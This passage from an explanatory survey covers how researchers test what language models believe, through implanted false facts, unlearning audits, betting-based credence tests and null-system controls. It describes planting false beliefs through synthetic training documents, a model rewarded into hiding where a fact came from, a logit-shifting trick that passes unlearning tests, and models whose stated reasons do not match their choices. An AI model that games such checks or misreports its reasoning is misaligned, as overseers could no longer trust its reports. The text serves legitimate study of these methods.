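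A stricter test looked for any difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements about 59 of these facts, then tested it on the remaining one. The implanted true facts served as a control, because without them the probe could have detected recent training on synthetic documents instead of falsehood. The table shows how the results of document training depended on the fact's plausibility.

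| Kind of false fact | Number in the main study | Example | Kept when challenged | Missed by the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Usually | All |
| Event before the training data ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | None |
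| Blatant falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less reliably | None |

The results in the top row are less impressive than they look, because implanting a belief is easy when there is nothing to overcome. The original model had no information about these events, and it often favoured the false version already, since the true events were surprising and the false versions usually denied them.

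A model may still believe an implanted fact that the stricter probe flags. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, and the probe's direction partly matched features for whether something is normal or unusual, so the probe may have detected that a claim was unexpected. The direction also overlapped with features for hypothetical scenarios. If the probe detected that the model treated the claim as hypothetical, that would be a better reason to doubt that the model believed it.

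Researchers still have to establish that such training worked, as Smith and colleagues point out. But because they control the training, they can compare the trained model with the model before training, a copy trained to pretend, and a copy given true facts by the same method. Each comparison rules out a different explanation of the results.

### When the test becomes the target

Training a model on documents to make it believe a fact requires a new run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed inside a special tag. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each fact in the tag before its document. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning the tag. On simple questions,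 the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

The resulting beliefs held up less well against objections than beliefs from document training. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the rate stayed at or below 20%, even though the model acted on the facts about 90% of the time. The model was mostly following the tag openly.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded Qwen3-8B for acting on a fact without naming the tag as its source. On some tests, its score rose almost to the level reached by document training. But they warn that the scores are harder to trust because the reward targeted the same behaviour that the scores measured. The model could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more firmly.

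They therefore added a test that they had not trained the models on. It used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a network into the words that those activations make more likely later on. For a false fact, the lens showed words such as "false" and "wrong" in the original model. In the model trained with tags, it showed few such words for a false fact inside the tag, much as it did for a true one. In a model trained on documents about one false fact, it also showed few such words for that fact, but still showed them for other falsehoods. These results are evidence against the models privately rejecting the facts, although the words might also be missing because a model was not evaluating the claim at all.

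Training a model on documents about a single false claim also made it worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a substance called orrenite. The trained model and the original therefore differ in more than the one belief researchers meant to change, so differences in their behavior may not come from that belief alone.

### A model that never had the fact

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove what it learned from certain data. Interest in it comes partly from laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The clearest standard for success is matching a model retrained from scratch without that data. Retraining a large model for every request would cost too much, so developers use cheaper approximations, and researchers check these on models small enough to retrain.

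Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught nine small language models two sets of invented facts and then tried to remove one set. They made their reference model by repeating the training without that set. They included the other set to make the task hard, because restoring the version from before training would erase both sets. If a model had learned only the facts to be removed, restoring that version would have been a perfect solution.

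Even the reference model varies between training runs, because chance affects training. When Yang and Yeung retrained the reference models, 90% of the differences in surprisal for individual facts were below 0.93 nats. Nats measure surprisal using natural logarithms, so 0.93 nats is a factor of about 2.5 in probability. Smaller differences between an unlearned model and a retrained one may therefore be due to chance.

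The reference also helps expose bad tests. One natural rule passes a model only if it keeps the other facts almost intact and returns almost to its earlier state after relearning the removed facts. Yang and Yeung applied such a rule, together with their test for forgetting, to the retrained models. Only one of 45 passed, so the pass marks were wrong.

### The same fact in other words

Researchers often judge unlearning by asking the original questions again and comparing the answers with those of a retrained model. Yang and Yeung found that this method gives good scores to models that still have the information. They tested the facts in wordings that neither the original training nor the unlearning had used. Among models that looked adequate on the original wordings, surprisal for the removed facts was on average 2.82 nats lower than for facts the model had never learned, which corresponds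 to about 17 times the probability.

Their test measures how much the surprisal of a fact has changed since before the model learned anything about it. It then compares that change with the change for facts that nobody ever taught the model. Here is an invented example:

| Fact | Surprisal in the original model | Surprisal after unlearning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed fact, original wording | 9.0 | 9.3 | +0.3 |
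| Removed fact, new wording | 9.0 | 6.5 | −2.5 |
| Never-learned fact | 9.0 | 9.3 | +0.3 |

The comparison with facts the model never learned matters because unlearning can damage a model generally. Such damage would raise the surprisal of every fact, so a poor method could appear to have erased a specific one.

Yang and Yeung applied this test to 820 unlearned models, and 498 failed. Methods that train a model to give different answers to particular sentences did worst, with 77% to 87% of their models failing. Methods that changed the weights more directly were better at removing a fact in all its wordings, but they also damaged the facts the model was supposed to keep.

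An earlier version of the test had rejected none of the 820 because it used too few facts. It ranked four removed facts against four never-learned ones. Even the most extreme result, with all four removed facts scoring lowest, would occur by chance one time in 70, since there are 70 ways to choose four items from eight. With up to 20 models compared at once, the usual correction for multiple tests required a probability of one in 400 or less, so no model could fail, however much it remembered. Using 16 never-learned facts lowered the smallest possible probability to one in 4,845, and some models then failed.

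A model can pass the test without having fully forgotten. Of the models that passed, only 28% were as close to the never-learned state as retrained models normally are to each other. Some methods made the correct answers far less probable than a retrained model would. A model never trained on a fact would not single out the right answer as especially improbable, so an excessively low probability can itself be a trace of what the model learned.

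Someone could also cheat on such tests. Yang and Yeung lowered the logits of the correct answers by a fixed amount and changed nothing else in the model. In 12 of 45 cases, this was enough to pass all the tests that relied only on the model's predictions.

### Traces inside the network

A network's internal activity might reveal knowledge that doesn't show in its outputs. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, studied this in image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. They used several unlearning methods to remove one category of image from a trained network, and trained ten other networks from scratch without that category. They then compared the networks' activations using a similarity index, which is 1 when the pattern of similarities and differences among images is the same in both networks.

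| Network | Accuracy on the removed category | Accuracy on the other categories | Similarity to retrained networks on the removed category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.35% | 0.580 |
| Another retrained network | 0% | 98.74% | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 98.98% | 0.517 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.39% | 0.603 |
| UNSIR | 0% | 27.55% | 0.017 |

SCRUB, SSD and UNSIR are unlearning methods. SCRUB succeeded completely on accuracy, but the activations it produced were less like those of the retrained networks than the original network's were before unlearning. The row for another retrained network shows that chance differences in training are too small to explain the gap.

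But a low similarity score can mean either that the network retains information about the category or that unlearning damaged it, since the index measures how closely the network resembles one that never saw the data. UNSIR had the lowest score because it badly damaged the network, as its accuracy on the other categories shows. Yong and colleagues also briefly retrained the unlearned networks on a few of the removed images, and report that the mismatches they found made the category quicker to recover.

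Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tried to measure how much information remains in a language model. They trained probes to decode whether a text belonged to the set that the model was supposed to forget, such as profiles of fictional authors. The probes still succeeded after every major unlearning method they tested. To separate what the method had erased from what it had left, they compared the activations before unlearning (*B*) with those after it (*U*). If *Y* is whether a text was in the removed set, and *I* is the information that activations carry about *Y*, then

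*I*(*Y*; *B*) = erased information + residual information

*I*(*Y*; *U*) = new information + residual information

Residual information is the information about *Y* that the activations before and after unlearning share. Suppose the activations carried 0.9 bits before unlearning and 0.6 afterwards, and that 0.5 of those bits were the same information. Unlearning would have erased 0.4 bits, left 0.5 and added 0.1. Subtracting 0.6 from 0.9 would suggest that only 0.3 bits were erased, because it would count the new 0.1 bits as information that had survived. Goel and colleagues estimate the shared part by training one probe on each model and requiring the two probes to make the same predictions.

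Goel and colleagues found that models with more residual information were more vulnerable to known methods of reconstructing the removed text. This is a reason to take the measure seriously, but the name "residual knowledge" overstates what it measures. The probe decodes whether a text was in the removed set, not what the text states. If the removed texts differ from the others in subject or style, a model that never saw the removed texts might also carry the information needed to tell the two sets apart. The study compares the unlearned model with the model before unlearning, so its measure cannot separate memory of the removed texts from a general ability to detect such differences. Applying the same probes to a model retrained without those texts would help to separate the two.

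### Recovered or relearned?

Facts that seem to be gone from a model can return after a little more training. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe a model that had learned about an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. When asked to name one of the author's books besides *Promise by the Seine*, it answered *Le Petit Sultan*. After unlearning, it gave the meaningless title "Tensor Law". The researchers then trained it only on questions and answers about *Promise by the Seine*, and *Le Petit Sultan* came back.

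Hu and colleagues removed every mention of the missing title from the new training text and checked that nobody could infer it from what remained, so the model could not have learned it again from that text. A title as arbitrary as *Le Petit Sultan* is also almost impossible to guess, so the model must have retained information about it. Their method recovered missing names and titles more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after more extensive unlearning.

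A test can be inconclusive even when the retraining text leaves out the answer. Hu and colleagues also recovered the name "Hermione Granger" by training a model on passages about other characters in the *Harry Potter* books. The model had almost certainly seen the name in its original training, before the experiment, so the name's return is weak evidence about whether unlearning had removed what the experiment taught it. With other facts, a model might work out the answer from related information.

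A stronger control is to give the same additional training to a matched model that never learned the fact. If both models then produce the answer, the training supplied it or made it easy to guess. If only the unlearned model produces it, that model had retained something about the fact. The control works even when the new training includes the fact itself, because researchers can compare how quickly the two models learn it. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured human memory in a similar way in the 1880s, by recording how much less time it took to relearn a list than to learn it at first. Yang and Yeung's retrained models would suit this comparison well, since they differ from the unlearned ones mainly in never having been trained on the removed facts.

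When a model gives the right answer after someone rewords the question, its parameters have not changed, so the fact was already available for use. A dispositionalist and a representationalist could both accept that the model knew it, at least in part. When the answer returns only after further training, researchers have changed the system they were testing, which a cryptographer's knowledge extractor never does. The original parameters held enough to make recovery easy, but the model could not use the fact in its answers or its reasoning. It is more accurate to say that this model kept a trace of the fact than that it still knew it.

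## Do a model's decisions reveal its degrees of belief?

A model that cannot use a fact in its answers or reasoning will not act on it either. Psychologists and economists have long reasoned in the opposite direction, from people's choices to what they believe and how strongly they believe it.

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a patient has kidney disease and is then offered a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If its credence is 60%, the expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, so it should accept. The bet breaks even at a credence of one third, so declining suggests a credence below that, which conflicts with the stated 60%. Changing the odds can narrow the range. A model that accepts at 4 to 1 but declines at 2 to 1 acts as if its credence were between 20% and 33%.

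This reasoning depends on what the bettor wants, since a cautious person may turn down a good bet for fear of losing. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that experimenters usually pay people and assume they prefer more money, but nobody can safely assume how a language model values imaginary points. Models are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can ask for a probability and a decision in separate conversations. With people, asking for the probability can influence the decision that follows.

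### Probabilities that fit together

Credences are coherent if they are consistent with the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can guarantee a profit by combining bets at those odds, which is known as making a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for Dutch books in 15 models' forecasts of share returns. One model gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range of returns, 0.3833 to the next range, and 0.8167 to the two ranges together, although the first two sum to 0.7833. Someone could buy a ticket on each separate range, sell a ticket on the combined range, and make 0.0334 whatever happened.

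The guaranteed profit differed about a hundredfold between models. For the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, the profit rose when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning. It almost vanished when the researchers asked for all 14 probabilities at once, so this model could make its answers consistent when it saw the questions together. Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. As Andrews and Sarkar note, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

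Incoherent answers can also come from coherent credences. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 and three other models that are now obsolete. They asked about pairs of events, such as rain and cold weather, and combined the answers in sums that should equal zero, including these two:

P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*) − P(*A* or *B*)

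P(*A*) + P(*B* and not *A*) − P(*A* or *B*)

People's answers average about zero on the first sum but are positive on the second, and the models' answers showed much the same pattern. One explanation of the human pattern is that people think of a few sample cases and then pull their estimate towards 0.5. Suppose this turns a credence *θ* into a judgment of 0.8*θ* + 0.1. Credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 make the second sum zero, but the resulting judgments of 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50 make it 0.1. The extra tenths cancel in the first sum because it adds two terms and subtracts two. The pattern is weak evidence that models reason as people do, since a system that answered 0.5 to everything would also produce it.

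The best models have since become much more coherent. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven of them on problems where the answer depends on something the model must infer, such as whether a news source is careful. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the source is careful, a 90% chance that a report is true if the source is careful, and a 50% chance if it isn't. When asked directly how likely the report is to be true, the model should answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the calculated and direct figures differed by less than two percentage points on average. Three other models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In all seven models, less coherent answers tended to be less accurate.

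### One hidden number

People's judgments are not fully coherent either, yet we find it useful to say that people believe things. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder therefore used a different test. They supposed that a model has one hidden number for each case, its credence, and that each of its answers about the case reflects this number imperfectly. If so, an observer who estimates the number from some of the answers should be able to predict the others.

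They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, the researchers asked for 16 outputs in separate conversations. Three were reports of how likely the event was: a numerical probability, a choice between five ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the rest put the same four choices in three different ways:

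| Act if the probability is at least | Equivalent bet: gain if right, against a loss of 1 | Equivalent cost of missing a case, against 1 for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 19 |

The hidden number *z* lies between 0 and 1. For each decision, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

log odds of acting = *α* + *β* × log odds of *z*, with *β* greater than 0

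Economists call this kind of equation a logit model. The log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The researchers estimated *α* and *β* from one set of cases and made predictions for another. Because *β* is positive, a higher credence makes acting more likely. If *β* is large, the model switches sharply from "no" to "yes" at some credence, whereas its choices are erratic if *β* is small. To give *z* the scale of a probability, they also assumed that the model's numerical reports equal *z* on average.

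In a stricter version, they predicted decisions put in a way that the equation had not been fitted to. Here they replaced the log odds of *z* with the difference between the log odds of *z* and those of the threshold *τ* that the prompt implies. To work through an invented example, let *α* be 0 and *β* be 2. The odds of acting are then the square of (odds of *z* ÷ odds of *τ*). Suppose a model would screen a patient at the 20% threshold but not at the 33.3% threshold, and we want to predict whether it will accept the 9-to-1 bet. To keep the sums short, allow only three credences, equally likely at the start:

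| Credence | Chance of screening at 20% | Chance of not screening at 33.3% | Chance of both | Probability of this credence, given both choices | Chance of accepting the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.5% | 95.3% | 15.7% | 20% | 50% |
| 25% | 64.0% | 69.2% | 44.3% | 56% | 90% |
| 50% | 94.1% | 20.0% | 18.8% | 24% | 98.8% |

The odds for a credence of 25% are 1/3, and the odds for a 20% threshold are 1/4. The ratio is 4/3 and its square is 16/9, so the chance of screening is 16/25, or 64%. Dividing each figure in the "both" column by the column's total gives the probabilities of the three credences. Weighting the last column by these probabilities gives an 84% chance that the model will accept the bet. The real calculation does the same for every credence from 0 to 1.

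In the main test, the researchers predicted all the decisions from the three likelihood reports, and then the reports from the decisions. They measured how often the predictions correctly ordered pairs of cases in which the model's answers differed, where guessing would score 50%. Predictions scored 80% to 95% for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. For the strongest models, predictions also stayed accurate for an area or a way of asking the question that the researchers had left out of the fitting. A single numerical report had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

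### Why the test could have failed

A model's answer might depend on a patient's age in one prompt and on the word "bet" in another. Its answers to some prompts would then be poor predictors of its answers to others, and no single degree of belief would predict them all.

The test can fail only because the researchers restricted how *z* relates to the answers. Without restrictions, a number between 0 and 1 could fit any behaviour, since its first 16 binary digits could list the answers to 16 yes-or-no questions. The researchers rule this out by requiring that a higher credence make acting more likely. For example, there are 16 ways to accept or decline four bets, but a bettor who strictly followed one credence could produce only five of them. Smolin and Wilder also tried two hidden numbers per case and more flexible curves, and neither predicted the answers noticeably better.

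A model can pass this test and still break the rule for betting. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one, though this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. A weaker model that reports 60% credence and declines a bet at 2 to 1 might therefore accept such bets reliably once its credence passes 70%. Its choices would still vary with one underlying credence, but they would not follow the stated odds, perhaps because the model is risk-averse.

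Every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering, so a strong model may have written down a probability each time and applied the rule to it. It would still be using a credence, but the results do not show that models are as coherent when they answer immediately. The tests also covered only single decisions about yes-or-no questions.

### When words and choices disagree

If a stated probability sums up what a model knows about a patient, the model's decision should contain no further information about whether the patient is ill. A model might give many patients a 30% chance of disease but choose to treat only some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the others, the model was using information that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies in simplified diagnosis tasks, though they were small for the strongest models.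 They had to assume that the value of treating someone depends only on whether the person is ill. Otherwise, a preference for treating patients of a certain description could explain any choice.

The mismatch can be larger outside such tasks. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, reported inconsistencies between models' stated beliefs and their actions, including whether they bet in the direction those beliefs imply. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a similar gap in a chess-like game with hidden information, where a model's move may not match the belief it states at that moment.

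Models are even less reliable when they explain their choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them. The researchers estimated a weight for each quality from the models' past choices. If efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and drug A is one level better on it, efficacy adds 1.5 to A's score relative to the other drug. These weights predicted 80.4% of new choices. But when a model named the quality that had mattered most, it picked the one with the largest estimated contribution only 61.0% of the time. Some of this mismatch may come from errors in the estimated weights. The models almost never named a deliberately irrelevant quality, such as the thickness of the border on the label, so they were not choosing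 qualities at random.

### The evidence behind a credence

Two people can have the same credence for very different reasons. Someone who has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 should both expect heads with probability 0.5. If the next toss is heads, the first should move much further. For an observer who starts with no view about the coin, the probability of heads after *k* heads in *n* tosses is

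(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

One more head therefore moves the first person to 3/5, or 0.60, and the second to 22/43, or about 0.51.

In Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, the *content* of a belief is its current prediction, and its *weight* is the number of new observations that the prediction is worth. To measure weight, the researchers gave models some evidence about a coin, followed it with *m* new tosses, and estimated how strongly the final answer depended on the proportion of heads in the old evidence (*a*) and in the new tosses (*S*). The weight is then

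*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*

An ideal observer who sees 64 tosses and then 16 more is four times as sensitive to the proportion in the first set as to the proportion in the second. So *w*, the number of tosses the first set counts as, is 16 × 4 = 64. A model equally sensitive to both proportions would have a *w* of 16, so it would be treating the first 64 tosses as if they were only 16.

Li and colleagues gave nine open models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list of heads and tails or as a summary of the totals, which contains the same evidence about the coin. For six of the models, the researchers then chose cases where the list and the summary had led to almost the same estimate, and added the same 16 tosses to each. In four of these models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In the fifth it moved 2.5 times as far after a list, and in the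 sixth it moved about as far after either. Across all nine models, the 64 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 tosses when listed and 9 to 151 when summarized, depending partly on how the researchers worded the question. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

The researchers suggest that these models work out an answer again from the text each time, rather than keeping a count of the evidence behind it. Two further results fit this explanation. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the totals, the weight was between 58 and 67 for both forms. When the researchers changed the activations of two small models to produce a certain prediction, 16 new tosses mostly removed the change, while an unrelated passage of the same length left it in place. No text supported the altered prediction, so the models could not work it out again from the text.

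Leading commercial models also differed. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both a summary and a list a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave a list.

These results limit what the hidden number can explain. It can predict a model's choices about a case as it stands, but the model's choices in two cases with the same number may differ once the model receives new evidence.

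### Whose belief is it?

Combining 16 answers from 16 conversations assumes that they come from one believer. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the candidates for that believer. The hardware is a poor candidate, because a company may move the processing of one conversation from New York to Texas to California, and each machine handles many conversations at once. The model, meaning its design and parameters, is common to all its conversations. But it does not change when a user supplies new information, and it can behave very differently from one conversation to the next. Chalmers prefers the "thread", a conversation that continues even if the company switches to another model partway through. Beckmann and Butlin think the case is stronger for the "virtual instance", which is one model running in one conversation.

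The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that the transcript is almost the only thing connecting one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention heads also carry information forward. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a conversation, it draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens. But a model could use the transcript and its parameters to recompute everything those links carry, so Birch could answer that they add no lasting memory of their own.

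The believer may also be a persona, either within one conversation or across many. Beckmann and Butlin take this idea seriously because the malicious character that emergent misalignment can give a model appears in many unrelated conversations. The lightly trained personas that Sturgeon and colleagues studied are weaker candidates, because the model's truth-probe scores barely changed.

Smolin and Wilder measured part of this by having two models reason about a case five times and asking for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them, whereas none should if the belief belonged entirely to the model. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions that followed another, though usually less well than answers that followed the same reasoning as the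 decision. Beliefs about these cases therefore seem to come partly from what all of a model's conversations have in common and partly from what happens in each one.

### Is acting "as if" enough?

A sceptic can still say that these predictions show only that a model acts as if it had credences, because a table of answers like Ned Block's could pass the same test. Representationalists would want to find the hidden number in the activations, change it, and see the 16 answers change together. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise look for both internal representations and dispositions to act.

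Interpretationists reply that belief does not require any particular internal state. Economists' theories of human belief don't require one either. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences are sufficiently coherent acts as if they were maximising expected utility according to some set of probabilities. Economists call those probabilities the person's beliefs.

The reply does not imply that every predictable object has beliefs. Wilder argues that the predictions have to come from assuming that the system does roughly what would be rational given its beliefs, because one can explain any behaviour by inventing strange enough beliefs and desires. Some of the weaker models did poorly by that standard, so an interpretationist has grounds to deny that they had definite credences about these cases, even if they stated credences fluently.

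## What do the methods report about systems whose workings are known?

Some of the weaker models failed Smolin and Wilder's test for credences, so passing it is informative. Researchers can also check a method by applying it to a system they already understand and counting the method's mistakes. If the system lacks the property that the method is meant to detect, it is called a null system, and any detection is a false alarm. A network with random parameters is a common null system. When engineers know a machine's design completely, researchers can use it to find what a method misses.

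### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

The best-known null system is a dead salmon, described in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009). Bennett, Baird and colleagues put the salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner measures a signal related to brain activity in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. The researchers tested 8,064 voxels for a difference between looking at photographs and resting. Sixteen voxels passed the test, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

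Each test used a threshold of *p* < 0.001, meaning that a voxel with no real response would pass one time in 1,000. This is stricter than the more usual threshold of 5%, at which 1,000 independent tests with nothing to find will yield about 50 false positives, but 8,064 tests at 0.001 will still yield about eight. Sixteen would not be surprising either, because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise and so tend to pass together.

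The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 tests, a 5% threshold becomes 0.005%, and the chance of any false positive stays at or below 5%. Other corrections are less strict and limit the expected share of false positives among the findings. Bennett and colleagues tried one correction of each type, and no voxels remained significant, even when they relaxed the limit to 25%.

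Such corrections were already standard in the software, but many researchers did not use them. In the journal version of the study, Bennett, Baird and colleagues examined 260 relevant papers in *NeuroImage* from 2008 and found that 74% had corrected for multiple comparisons. They also warned that correction does not solve every problem. If researchers pick the voxels that correlate best with a behaviour and then report the correlation from the same data, it will be too high. The same happens if they try a probe on every layer of a network and report the best layer's score on the examples used to choose it.

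### Three video games on one chip

The salmon had no brain activity to find, but Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a system that does compute. It was the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors and treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

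Engineers understand this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The circuit that adds is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to this description.

Jonas and Kording removed transistors from a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. These transistors help with simple operations, such as addition, that one game may need to start and another may not. A neuroscientist might mistakenly conclude from the same results that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

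Jonas and Kording next computed tuning curves, which neuroscientists use to describe how a neuron's firing rate changes with some feature of the world. They counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike". A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but the five they examined had no direct role in setting it. The tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

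Correlations were misleading in a different way. Most pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, which suggests that they work independently, yet a model that assumed independence predicted very poorly how many would switch together. Brain recordings show the same pattern, and researchers often hope to learn from it how neurons interact, but on the chip it arose from very simple interactions.

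Some methods did find real features of the design. One tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns. Two of these followed the chip's clock and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but the six patterns did not show how the chip adds two numbers.

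The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand such a machine. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues illustrates them with a cash register. One can know that it adds, what procedure it follows, such as carrying digits from one column to the next, or which parts carry out that procedure. Jonas and Kording learned a lot about the chip's parts but very little about its procedures. A game uses many procedures at once, so the effect of removing a transistor is hard to interpret. They suggest the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation.

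Jonas and Kording accept that a brain's regions may be more specialised than a microprocessor's, so a method could fail on the chip and still work on a brain. But anyone using the method would need an independent reason to think it does. The chip ought to have been the easier case, because it is small and has one type of transistor, and because researchers can experiment on every part of it.

### Probes on random networks

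*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the salmon experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers gave the network random parameters, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for activation patterns that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level without correction for multiple comparisons. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted whether a review was positive better than guessing.

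Correcting for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, but the probe may still succeed, because a random network can preserve information about its input. BERT with random parameters starts with an arbitrary list of numbers for each word, but the list is the same every time the word appears. A probe can therefore learn that the list for "awful" usually goes with a bad review, even though the network has learned nothing about films or feelings.

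The fair comparison is therefore with random networks rather than with guessing. The paper proposes running the same analysis on *B* random networks and calculating

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (*B* + 1)

If 7 out of 100 random networks matched the trained network's score, *p* would be 8/101, or about 0.08, which is too high to pass at 5%. On 1,000 review sentences, probes beat guessing in every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them in any layer from probes on 100 random versions of the network. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed.

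Trained networks sometimes pass this test. In the same paper, probes decoded the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m, a small language model. The null systems kept the model's learned list of numbers for each word but had random parameters in all the later layers. Those lists already contained a lot of geographic information (*R*² ≈ 0.45). Random layers reduced the figure to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The difference was clear by the last layers, so the trained layers had added something that the words alone did not supply.

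The results for film reviews also do not show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. The words in a review indicate its sentiment so clearly that a probe can do well without using anything the network has learned. Othello is a better test because a list of moves does not directly show which discs have flipped. The nonlinear probe for Othello was far more accurate on the trained network than on a random one.

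A random network is a rather weak null system for studying belief. A truth probe might easily score higher on a trained model than on a random one by detecting what people commonly say, which only the trained model has learned. A better null system would have learned everything the original model has about what people say, but lack the belief in question. The model that Slocum and colleagues told to pretend that cakes bake at 450°F comes closer to this.

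### Sparse autoencoders

Anyone training a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for meaningful patterns in activations without labels. It rests on the idea that a layer can represent more concepts than it has activations, by giving each concept its own direction, or pattern across many activations, and using only a few at a time. The autoencoder learns a long list of directions, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and tries to rebuild each set of activations *x* from a few of them:

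*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Each direction is called a feature, and *z* measures how active it is. In the standard design, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the *z* values. The penalty pushes most of these values to zero.

Suppose a layer has two activations, currently 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild (3, 4) exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The *z* values sum to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours using the single feature. A real autoencoder might learn 73,728 features for a layer of 2,304 activations.

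To find out what a feature stands for, researchers collect passages in which it is active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They then score how well a language model can use the description to identify where the feature is active. A high score is supposed to show that the feature is meaningful.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on versions of them with random parameters. The interpretability scores were often similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, they gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. An autoencoder can apparently find easily described features in any network that treats the same word consistently.

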